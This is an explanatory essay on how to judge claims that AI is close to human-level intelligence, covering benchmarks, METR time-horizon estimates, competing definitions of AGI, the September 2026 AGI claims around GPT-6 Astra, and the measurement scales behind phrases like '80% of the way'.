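# How to judge how close AI is to human-level intelligence

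## What a claim of closeness consists of

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) would be a computer system that performs as well as people do. People often comment on how close today's systems are to this, describing one as at the level of a PhD student, another as 80% of the way to human ability, and another as already human-level. Strictly, "human level" means performance equal to that of a stated group of people on a stated set of tasks. Many claims name neither the people nor the tasks, which makes them hard to check and even harder to compare. The related term artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to an AI system with broad ability at or above human level. Definitions differ on how broad the ability has to be and which humans set the standard.

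### Models, agents and benchmarks

The systems that attract such claims are mostly large language models, or have one at their core. A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Developers first train it to predict the next word of a text. The training software compares the network's guess with the actual next word, then adjusts the values slightly to make that word more probable, and repeats this across an enormous body of text. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports the argument of Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, that this task is special because doing it well takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar, so the trained model can do things that nobody trained it for directly. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts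 problems and the training makes whatever earned a good score more likely next time.

A model by itself takes in text or images and puts out text. An AI agent is a model together with software that turns its output into action. The model writes a command, the software runs it, and the result goes back to the model as new input. This repeats until the model finishes or hits a limit. During a test, the software around the model, called its harness, determines what memory and tools the model has and how many attempts it gets, so the same model can get different scores in different harnesses.

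A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. One of the best known, Humanity's Last Exam, has 2,500 questions on subjects from mathematics to ancient languages. A consortium of nearly 1,000 researchers (Texas A&M University, 2026) created it because the leading models were already doing very well on existing exams and they wanted a harder one.

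Benchmarks usually become saturated, meaning that the best systems score so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer distinguishes them. Measurements become less precise even before scores reach 100%. For example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of software task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because testers need plenty of tasks that a model fails to find the length at which it starts to fail, and METR's collection had few tasks that long. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, but she did conclude that her forecasts from two months earlier had been much too conservative.

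### Target, scale and reading

Any claim that an AI system is close to human level has three parts: a target, a scale and a reading. The target is the human performance the system is compared with. The scale defines what counts as distance from the target. The reading is the result of testing a particular system in a particular way. A speaker can leave any of these unstated, and the listener will fill it in, often without noticing.

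The claim "this model is at PhD level" compares the model with people who have doctorates, but leaves unclear what it has to match them at. The comparison could be with a physicist answering physics questions, a physicist answering questions in every subject, or a specialist in each subject in turn, the last of which is a standard no living person meets. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, find the same ambiguity in the large AI companies' definitions of AGI. Each could be read as a comparison with the best human at a task, a human picked at random, or some average over everybody.

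The scale behind "PhD level" ranks systems by educational stage, from school pupil to graduate to doctor. If a model moves from "graduate" to "PhD", the labels don't show how large the advance was or how it compares with the previous one. Percentage scores look more exact, but they may have the same weakness. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* (the "y" is the vertical axis of a progress chart), argues that a small step in a benchmark score could correspond to a huge gain in real ability or to almost none. On that view, scores can show that one model is better than another, but not that it is twice as good or whether progress is speeding up.

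The reading is usually a score on written exam questions. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* called Humanity's Last Exam a PhD-level benchmark and reported a score of 48.4% for Google's Gemini 3, along with experts' warnings that this did not indicate AGI. "PhD-level" describes how hard the questions are, not what people with PhDs would score. A chemist would presumably miss most of the questions on ancient languages, so 48.4% could be well above what any one person would score and well below what a panel of specialists would. The exam's questions also have known answers, whereas a doctoral student spends several years on a question that nobody has answered.

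Even with the questions held fixed, the scoring rule can move the reading a good deal. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 short questions that are meant to be easy for people, arranged in groups of four close variants. The results for the five best models depended on what counted as success:

| What counts as success | Result for the five best models |
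| --- | --- |
| A right answer on a single try | 96% to 98% of questions |
| At least one right answer in 16 tries (four at each variant) | 100% of groups |
| All 16 answers right | 85.8% of groups, on average |

The benchmark is saturated under the most generous rule, but the strictest rule still separates the models. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors fell at random, it would get all 16 answers right in only about 61% of groups (0.97 to the power of 16). The strict figure is higher than that, so the errors must cluster on particular questions, which a single-try average does not reveal.

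Fully specified, the PhD claim might be that on written physics questions with known answers, with one attempt at each and no internet access, the model's average score equals that of people with a doctorate in physics. Somebody could check that claim, but it is much smaller than the one most listeners will have heard. The other two examples have different problems. "80% of the way" needs a scale with a zero point and equal steps, and "already human-level" mostly lacks a target.

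### Who needs the answer

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecast for a "superhuman AI researcher" to 2027. The most bullish of them had previously put even odds on its arrival before 2029. Their target is unusually definite. It is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They changed their forecast because METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Much forecasting relies on estimates of about this quality because better ones are scarce.

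Safety policy also depends on such judgments. According to *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study, AI developers have identified the automation of AI research as a key capability to monitor and prepare for, because very rapid progress could have enormous effects on national security and society. A company's promise to take extra precautions once its models match human researchers is worth little unless someone can tell when they do. Regulators face the same difficulty if they want reporting duties to begin at a given degree of automation. Financial interests can also depend on the answer. Fletcher and Khan describe how the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI made a declaration of AGI a contractual event, subject to verification by independent experts.

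Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how METR's chart of task lengths spread among researchers, engineers and businesspeople on social media. Many who posted about it implied, and some said outright, that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. The chart covers software engineering tasks, but these posts extended it to office work in general. A government that planned retraining or unemployment support around the broader claim would be relying on something METR had not measured.

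### What the strongest systems can do in December 2026

Cotra loosely estimates that early in 2026 the best model METR had measured could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person roughly 12 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, found that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that METR added tasks it estimates would take people far longer than those in its original collection.

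On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Yates (2026) reported in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that Alpöge found the proof working with Claude, Anthropic's language model. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a system in which a computer checks every logical step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published a day later by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certifies that both the statement and the proof are correct.

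The proof is hard to interpret, though, as evidence of what a model can do. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine's contrast between Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude and OpenAI's October release of 377 mathematical results, most of which came from a single prompt. While a result from a single prompt is evidence about the model, the proof is evidence about a mathematician and a model working together, and it doesn't show how far Claude would have got without Alpöge.

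Models of the same generation still get simple questions about pictures wrong, such as how many coffee mugs have no steam rising from them. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues collected. Individual human testers also made mistakes, getting about 91% of the original versions right. Models are also weak at work that calls for judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, too. Part of the explanation is probably that reinforcement learning is easier to apply where software can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics.

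No single level describes this mixture of abilities. One level often describes a person well enough because human abilities tend to be correlated. We can assume, for example, that someone who can contribute to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis can also count mugs. We can't make that assumption about current models, so "PhD level" may be accurate for the questions someone tested but badly wrong for untested ones.

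### The term AGI and the question behind it

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Gubrud (1997), *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper on future weapons. Gubrud meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace people in essentially any industrial or military operation that needs human intelligence. The term's wider use came from a separate source. Around 2002 the AI researcher Shane Legg suggested it to Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin as a title for their book, published in 2005. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he learned of Gubrud's paper only a few years later.

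Neither Gubrud nor Goertzel thought the human level was a natural stopping place. Goertzel told Musser that it is "an arbitrary point", and Gubrud expected AI systems to develop through varied and unexpected forms, "bypassing human equivalence". Yet by September 2026, when OpenAI suggested that AGI might have arrived, comparing AI with people had become the usual way to talk about its progress.

If Gubrud was right, a scale marked in human units could hide progress. A system might improve a great deal but show little or no movement if it stayed below the weakest person tested, between two marks on the scale, or above the best human. The questions are therefore how anyone can judge the distance between AI and human-level intelligence, and whether the human scale distorts that judgement so badly that measures without human units would work better.

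## What "human level" can mean

People who argue about whether AI has reached human level mostly have one of five targets in mind. The easiest is passing for a person in conversation, and the hardest is matching everyone at everything, or even humanity as a whole. A system can meet one target many years before another, so two people can agree on what a system can do and still disagree about whether it is at human level.

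### The targets in use

The oldest target is conversation. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game, now called the Turing test. A judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if judges can't reliably tell which is which. Language models have passed. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports on a March 2025 experiment at its San Diego campus by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen. Each judge chatted with a person and a model side by side for five minutes, then chose which was human. Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when it had been told to play a particular kind of person, and 36% of the time without that instruction. The test therefore largely measures imitation, and a model can fail by being too capable, for example by instantly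 answering hard questions in six languages.

Matching an ordinary adult is a broader target. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* cites the 1970 prediction by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, of machines that would "grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke". It also describes the "coffee test", often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, which a machine passes by entering a stranger's home and making coffee. Newer definitions usually leave out physical tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, sets the target as the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores models in ten domains. That is a higher bar than matching a typical adult, who may have forgotten most of school mathematics. To meet it in full, a model has to match the well-educated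 adult in every domain, so excellent mathematics can't make up for a poor memory.

A third target is to match experts in each field. *Levels of AGI* (2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposed grading systems by percentiles of skilled adults. "Competent AGI" has to equal at least the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and "Expert AGI" the 90th percentile. "Skilled" adults are those who have the skill in question, so the comparison group for English writing is adults who are literate and fluent in English. According to *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), the 2023 paper placed language models one level below Competent AGI, at "Emerging AGI", and judged that no deployed system had reached Competent AGI. That judgement is three years old, so it is weak evidence about current models.

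OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", as quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Checking whether AI meets this definition would take a list of the work people do, a value for each item, and evidence that AI does better on more than half of the total value. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, objected that the definition contains a value judgement, because what counts as valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. A task's market value also tends to fall once a machine can do it cheaply, so a system could automate a great deal of work while its share of valuable work grew very little. Using the prices of a fixed year would avoid this problem, but the charter doesn't specify one.

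One demanding target is to match every human at everything. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, seems to have had this in mind when he told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and OpenAI's newest model can't. AI would fail this standard if there were even one such task. Some would go further and compare AI with humanity as a whole. The University of Western Australia's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* treats people's ability to cooperate as the foundation of human intelligence. It offers no test, but one could be whether AI systems can keep science and industry going without people. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis went beyond anything an individual had managed, but it covers only one problem.

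### The September 2026 claims

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report of the same briefing in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Brockman also said that the term no longer had contractual consequences, as it once did in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the release, he said that Astra, the model before it or the one after would "cross most people's AGI threshold". This is a prediction about people's opinions, and it could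 come true without people changing what they mean by AGI or agreeing on a definition.

Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and that OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips. Huang had made a similar announcement earlier in the year, citing the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw (TechSpot, 2026). These are good reasons to ask which test he had in mind, though they don't make him wrong.

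He didn't name one, and accounts differ on whether Brockman did. The Next Web reports that Brockman used OpenAI's phrase about systems "generally smarter than humans", whereas AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. Even if he did use the phrase, it leaves much undefined. Rebecca Johnson asked which humans, smarter at what, and using what tools.

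The AGI Society, which is linked to a long-running AGI research conference, compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. It noted that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted. OpenAI had reported that Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which both test work by AI agents. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests learning in unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the harness, and the organisation that runs the benchmark said it was not claiming AGI. The Society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models for the Turing test and for the Lovelace test, in which a machine has to originate something its designers can't explain. Astra had not been directly evaluated on other proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

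The Society also distinguished Astra's abilities from OpenAI's. Within days of the two men's statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a stronger internal model produced the proof and that Astra then put it into checkable form and verified it. Crediting the whole achievement to Astra therefore means judging several of OpenAI's systems together as if they were one.

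Applied to the targets above, the evidence from September comes out roughly like this:

| Target | Astra in September 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Passing for human in conversation | Met by an earlier model, GPT-4.5; the AGI Society cites no direct test of Astra |
| An ordinary adult, physical tasks included | Untested; the coffee test would need a robot |
| A well-educated adult, in every cognitive domain | Not established; strong results in some domains can't stand in for the rest |
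| Experts in each field | Very strong in mathematics; not established across fields |
| Most economically valuable work | Not established; the agent scores leave many tasks undone and cover a small part of the economy |
| Every human at everything | Not met, judging by the simple picture questions that models of this generation still miss |
| Humanity together | Untested |

Brockman's claim therefore holds on the most lenient reading and is unproven on most of the others. Critics sometimes treat "unproven" as if it meant "false". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* also accuses them of moving the goalposts. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent sceptic, helped write the "well-educated adult" definition, but answered Huang with ten tasks from a bet he had made with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. Success at eight of the ten would count as strong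 evidence of generality. Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond people's, than of AGI. That seems fair as a criticism of the tasks' difficulty, but Marcus and Brundage had published their list well before Astra existed, which isn't true of any threshold Huang was using.

### The argument that AI is already there

The fullest case that AI has reached human level appeared in *Nature* seven months before Astra. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answered yes. The four academics, from philosophy, linguistics and computer science, argue roughly as follows:

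1. A system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. It needs breadth across domains and real competence within them.
2. Individual people have general intelligence. Nobody is perfect or can do everything, so general intelligence can't require perfection or universal mastery.
3. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. We should judge machines in the same way.
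4. Language models behave as the definition requires. They meet a first tier of evidence, which includes ordinary conversation (the GPT-4.5 result belongs here), and a second, which includes gold-medal performance at academic olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. A third tier, revolutionary scientific discovery, is more than we ask of people.
5. The things models lack are not essential. Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. An oracle that speaks only when asked could still be intelligent, and a chess master who took ten years to reach a given strength plays as well as one who took a single year.

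They conclude that current language models have general intelligence in the sense that individual humans do.

Several replies attack the third premise. Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, argued in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* that a big enough look-up table, with a stored reply for every possible input, could produce all the right behaviour without being intelligent at all. On this view, how a system arrives at its answers is legitimate evidence, and using it is not a bias against machines. Maudlin compares this with judging fruit in a shop. A glance is normally enough to tell that fruit is real, but not if you know that people have been working hard to make convincing imitations. Vannacci (2026) goes further in *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*. Engineers know that language models work by statistical prediction of text, and Vannacci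 argues that this is enough to explain their behaviour without inferring understanding. Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, accuses the essay of begging the question, arguing that it must settle what intelligence is before asking how anyone could detect it.

Vannacci's reply seems the weakest of these. We can know that a model learned by predicting text without knowing how it solves a given problem or which problems it will fail to solve. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the essay, told Erika Johnson that researchers have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded. Maudlin's look-up table is a good counterexample to any definition of intelligence by behaviour alone, but not to "human level" in the sense of equal performance. A table that diagnosed patients as accurately as doctors would be at human level in diagnosis, whether or not we thought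 it had a mind.

How a system produces its answers still matters for predicting its performance. If a person passes a medical exam, we can infer a good deal about what else that person can do, because we know how people come to pass exams. The inference is less reliable for a system that passes in a different way. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, describes an experiment on judging how reliable news sources are, in which models often reached the same classifications as people. But when the evidence was sparse or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently. This difference would matter to anyone relying on the model in hard cases, but comparing only the final classifications would not reveal it.

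Quattrociocchi and colleagues also dispute the fourth premise. Benchmarks isolate narrow skills, and developers increasingly train models on the tests themselves or on similar material, so high scores are poor evidence of how a model will handle unfamiliar tasks. This is a real gap in the essay's argument, but some of their supporting evidence now looks weak. They played down AI's successes with open mathematical problems partly because some such problems stay unsolved through obscurity, but that explanation doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis. They also treat economic definitions of AGI as a recent departure from the original idea, but Gubrud had already written in a 1997 paper about replacing people in industrial and military operations.

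Daniel Story raises a stronger objection in a short comment at Daily Nous. He notes that the authors define AGI by the tasks humans can do, but call it "anthropocentric bias" when a critic counts the tasks that need a body. Their treatment of purely mental tasks is inconsistent too. The first premise requires almost all of them, the fourth covers only a selection, and the second excuses failures because no person can do everything. But models fail some tasks that nearly everybody can do. The authors could answer that a blind person can't count the mugs in a photograph either, and is no less intelligent for it. That is true, but it suggests that their argument supports "generally intelligent" better than the "human-level" in their title. *Turing cycles* (2026) makes a related complaint, that they slip from discussing general intelligence to discussing AGI.

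Whether the fifth premise holds depends on the target. Will Conner, also commenting at Daily Nous, thought it plausible that general intelligence requires forming new goals in new situations, and found the comparison with an oracle too hasty. An oracle could meet a target that consists of answering questions, but not the one in OpenAI's charter, which specifies autonomous systems.

The essay concedes that any exact threshold is arbitrary. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) gives a reason for this in that cognitive abilities lie on a continuum, and people differ in them too. Failing a puzzle therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks reasoning altogether, though some critics have inferred this, nor does solving one prove that it has all of a person's reasoning ability. Calling a system "human-level" leaves out how far along the continuum it is, and on which abilities.

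### Is "human" a usable comparator?

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that "human-level intelligence" is a "sociological comparison" and can't define AGI. People differ too much in ability, education, culture and access to tools for "the level of a human" to be a definite standard. Choosing a representative human wouldn't solve the problem, Majumdar adds, because people aren't general in any formal sense. They are adapted to a narrow range of tasks and fail at things that are trivial for machines, such as large-scale arithmetic.

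Majumdar's alternative is to make every claim relative to four things. These are a family of tasks, a distribution μ that gives how often each task comes up, a measure of performance Π, and a budget B of computing, time, data and tools. The generality of a system A is then its average performance on tasks τ drawn from that distribution:

G(A) = E[Π(τ, A; B)]

A stricter version is the highest score that the system reaches on at least a share 1 − δ of the tasks, where δ is the share of bad results we will tolerate.

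Much depends on these choices. Suppose, for example, that a model has a 95% chance of solving each mathematics problem and a 60% chance of correctly answering each question about a picture, while for some group of people the chances are 70% and 91%.

| | Average, half the tasks mathematics | Average, 80% mathematics | Score reached on at least 90% of tasks (80% mathematics) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
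| Model | 77.5% | 88% | 60% |
| People | 80.5% | 74.2% | 70% |

The people score higher than the model on the first average and lower on the second, though the abilities of both are unchanged. The people lead again on the stricter measure because the model is weak on pictures, which make up a fifth of the tasks, a large enough share to matter. So Majumdar is right that a claim of "human level" is neither true nor false until somebody specifies the tasks and the scoring.

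Humans can still be a comparator even though people vary. The table uses a stated group of people with measured scores. We have to say which people we mean and sample them properly, but medicine and education do this routinely when they compare a patient or a pupil with a reference group. Majumdar's second argument, that humans are not general either, is a reason not to use people to define generality. It also challenges Chen and colleagues, who assume that humans have general intelligence and set aside the view that nobody does. But it doesn't weaken the more modest claim that a system performs as well as certain people on certain tasks.

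Majumdar also argues that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution of tasks can take away a system's AGI status. If that status depends on an average score, this can happen only to a system near the pass mark. When performance runs from 0 to 1, replacing 1% of the tasks can move the average by at most 0.01. A system that passes by more than that will still pass, and a claim to AGI that depends on a smaller margin is weak anyway.

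Popular claims most often omit the budget part of the framework. A commenter at Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* objected that models draw on energy, memory and data that no person has, and suggested comparing them with humans at equal energy and space. The commenter likened doing otherwise to firing a projectile from a cannon, comparing its path with a bird's and announcing that we have achieved flight. An employer deciding whether to buy an AI service needs a comparison at equal cost, not equal energy. The commenter's comparison is better for judging how efficient the underlying intelligence is.

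### How the target moves forecasts

The choice of target can shift a forecast by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047 of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It gave an even chance by 2116 of "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could be built to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

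The two milestones are nearly the same. Both concern what is feasible, not what employers adopt, and both require machines to be better and cheaper than people. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the second milestone should arrive no later than the first. Yet the researchers predicted it would arrive 69 years later. Perhaps "occupation" made them think of a whole working life, with its responsibilities and awkward cases, while "task" made them think of something a machine could do in an afternoon. The gap is a reason not to read much into any single date from that survey, which is also three years old.

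Lifland and colleagues' 2027 forecast for a superhuman AI researcher covers a single occupation, and they made it about three years after that survey, with much more evidence of rapid progress. The difference in targets can't explain the whole two-decade gap between 2027 and the earlier of the survey's two dates, because the forecasters and their evidence also differed. But it is consistent to expect AI to overtake the best AI researchers in 2027 and the last office profession much later, or to think, as Brockman does, that some version of AGI is already here.

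## When "halfway to human level" has a meaning

People can agree on exactly what human level means and still be unable to say how far AI is from it. Calling one system "better" than another requires only a scale that ranks them. Saying that one improvement was "a bigger jump" than another, or that a system is "80% of the way" to human level, also requires the steps on that scale to be equal in size. "Twice as good" requires a true zero as well. Most measures of AI clearly support only the claim that one system is better than another.

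### Order, distance and proportion

The psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens set out the standard classification of scales in 1946. An ordinal scale gives only order. Somebody who tests bathwater by hand can rank it as cold, warm or hot, but can't say whether cold to warm is a bigger change than warm to hot. On an interval scale, equal steps mean equal differences. Celsius is an interval scale, so going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same change as from 20 to 30. But its zero is just the freezing point of water, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 68 and 50, and the first is no longer double the second. A ratio scale also has a true zero. The Kelvin scale starts at the lowest possible temperature, and on it the two temperatures are about 293 and 283, so the warmer one is 3.5% hotter.

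| Claim about an AI system | Ordinal scale | Interval scale | Ratio scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It is better than the last one | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| This was a bigger jump than the one before | Usually not | Yes | Yes |
| It is 80% of the way to human level | No | Yes, from a stated starting point | Yes |
| It is twice as good | No | No | Yes |

"80% of the way" needs less than people might expect. If A is the starting point, B the present position and C human level, the fraction covered is

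(B − A) / (C − A)

The fraction of the way to human level is the progress since a starting point divided by the total distance from that point to human level, so the scale needs equal steps but not a true zero. Water heated from 20°C to 84°C is 80% of the way to boiling, in Fahrenheit as well as Celsius. The calculation needs a starting point, though, and people who say that AI is 80% of the way to human level rarely give one.

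### Two steps from a score to an ability

A benchmark score is a ratio scale if we only care about the score itself. A model that scores 20% has twice as many right answers as one that scores 10%. Problems arise when we use the score to measure something else. The Effective Altruism Forum post that found no good vertical axis for AI progress divides this inference into two steps, from the measurement to the thing measured, and then from the thing measured to what we care about.

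Suppose one person gets six out of ten on a mathematics test and another gets four. The first step is to infer from those scores how good each person is at answering questions of that kind. With only ten questions, luck could account for the difference. The second step is to infer how good each person is at mathematics, which also includes things like finding a proof or noticing that a problem is worth working on. After both steps, we can still say that the first person is probably better at mathematics, but hardly anyone would say 50% better.

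Sometimes both steps are short. A person who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional sprinter, because a stopwatch measures running speed well and running speed is what we wanted to know. A stopwatch is much less useful to a football scout. Faster players are better, other things being equal, but nobody knows how much footballing ability a tenth of a second is worth. The post points out that Zinedine Zidane did not run ten times faster than an ordinary professional.

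The post is slightly too generous in saying that order survives as long as both links are positive, meaning that higher values tend to go with higher values. If the correlation is 0.6 at each step, the correlation between the score and what we care about could be anything from −0.28 to 1. It is 0.36 if the errors at the two steps are unrelated, but they may not be. A developer that trains a model heavily on exam-style questions could raise its score while neglecting the abilities the exam was supposed to indicate. So even the claim that one model is better than another can be wrong, particularly if their scores are similar. Claims about distance are much less reliable, since distances are preserved only if both links follow something close to an exact law.

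### The same nine points

One model's score on a benchmark rises from 50% to 59%, and another's rises from 90% to 99%. Both gain nine percentage points, but whether they improve equally depends on how we convert scores into ability. A common alternative to counting points is log-odds.

Odds compare the chance of success with the chance of failure. A model that gets 90% of questions right has odds of 90 to 10, or 9, and a model that gets 99% right has odds of 99. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

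log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the share of right answers. Taking the logarithm makes every doubling of the odds an equal step, of about 0.69. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 59% has 0.36. A score of 90% has 2.20, and 99% has 4.60. The second model's gain is therefore more than six times the first's. Other ways of reading the same scores give other answers:

| How to read the gain | From 50% to 59% | From 90% to 99% |
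| --- | --- | --- |
| Percentage points | 9 | 9 |
| Log-odds | 0.36 | 2.40 |
| Growth in the number of right answers | 18% | 10% |
| Chance of getting ten questions in a row right | 0.1% to 0.5% | 35% to 90% |

The last row assumes that errors fall at random. The two gains are equal by the first reading, but the second gain is larger by log-odds and the first gain is larger by growth in right answers. All of these calculations are correct, and we can't tell from the scores alone which one to use.

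Log-odds have an advantage over percentages near the top of a test, where few percentage points are left to gain. Chess ratings use the same mathematics, so a given gap in rating always corresponds to the same odds of winning. But a perfect score has infinite log-odds, so if people score 100% on a test, no model could be halfway to them. Log-odds also magnify mistakes in the test. On a benchmark with 100 questions, one wrongly marked answer that takes a model from 99% to 98% lowers its log-odds by 0.70, nearly twice the gain from 50% to 59%.

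The choice of reading should depend on what the model is for. A company that pays a fixed price for each correctly sorted document should count percentage points, because nine more correct documents in every hundred are worth the same to it whatever the model's starting accuracy. If a job has ten steps that must all go right, raising the accuracy of each step from 90% to 99% matters enormously, while raising it from 50% to 59% hardly matters. Where someone can easily check answers, the earliest gains may matter most. If a model goes from never solving a kind of problem to solving it 9% of the time, it has a 61% chance of at least one success in ten independent tries.

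Real scores show the same dependence. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared six models' results on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, with their results on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. A slope of 1 would mean that a gap between two models is the same size on both exams. The slope was 0.98 in log-odds, 1.31 in percentage points and 1.98 in the logarithm of the score. Depending on the scale, then, the newer exam leaves the gaps between models almost unchanged, widens them by about a third or roughly doubles them. Six models are too few to estimate the slopes precisely, but all three slopes come from the same results, so they differ only because of the scale. Costa adds that log-odds are a natural choice for scores that can't go below 0 or above 100%, but not the only natural choice.

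The choice of scale can greatly change the fraction of the way a model has come to human level. Suppose an early model scored 50% on a benchmark, the current one scores 90%, and people score 99%. The current model has covered 82% of the distance (40/49) when measured in percentage points, but 48% when measured in log-odds.

### Asking experts for the fraction

Another approach is to skip the benchmarks and ask people who know the field. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate*, asked how far AI had come in twenty years compared with how far it had to go to reach human abilities. His own answer, for the probability-related areas he knew best, was 5–10% of the distance, with no noticeable acceleration. Over the next five years he put the question to researchers he met at conferences and other events. He asked about each field as people had conceived it twenty years earlier,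 because with hindsight it is easy to define a field around whatever succeeded. Some of the answers were:

| Researcher | Field | Year asked | Distance covered in twenty years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Melanie Mitchell | Reasoning by analogy | 2012 | 5% |
| Murray Shanahan | Representing knowledge | 2012 | 10% |
| Claire Cardie | Language | 2013 | 20% |
| Henry Kautz | Language | 2016 | 10%, faster in the last five years |
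| Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | 2014 | Under 1%, but accelerating |
| Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction (finding solutions that meet a set of conditions) | 2013 | Already past human level at the start |

Hanson inferred from the first few answers he received that, at current rates, AI was probably at least a century away from human level, and maybe many centuries. At 5–10% of the distance every twenty years, covering all of it takes 200 to 400 years.

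The inference depends heavily on who answers. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (HLAI is human-level AI) applied the same extrapolation to Hanson's roughly 15 experts and to 107 answers from a larger 2016 survey of machine learning researchers. Counting from 2020, the median time left was 372 years for Hanson's group and 36 years for the larger one. Experience explains part of the difference, because Hanson asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. In the 2016 survey, the extrapolation gave 142 years for the eight people with that much experience and 24 years for those with less than ten years.

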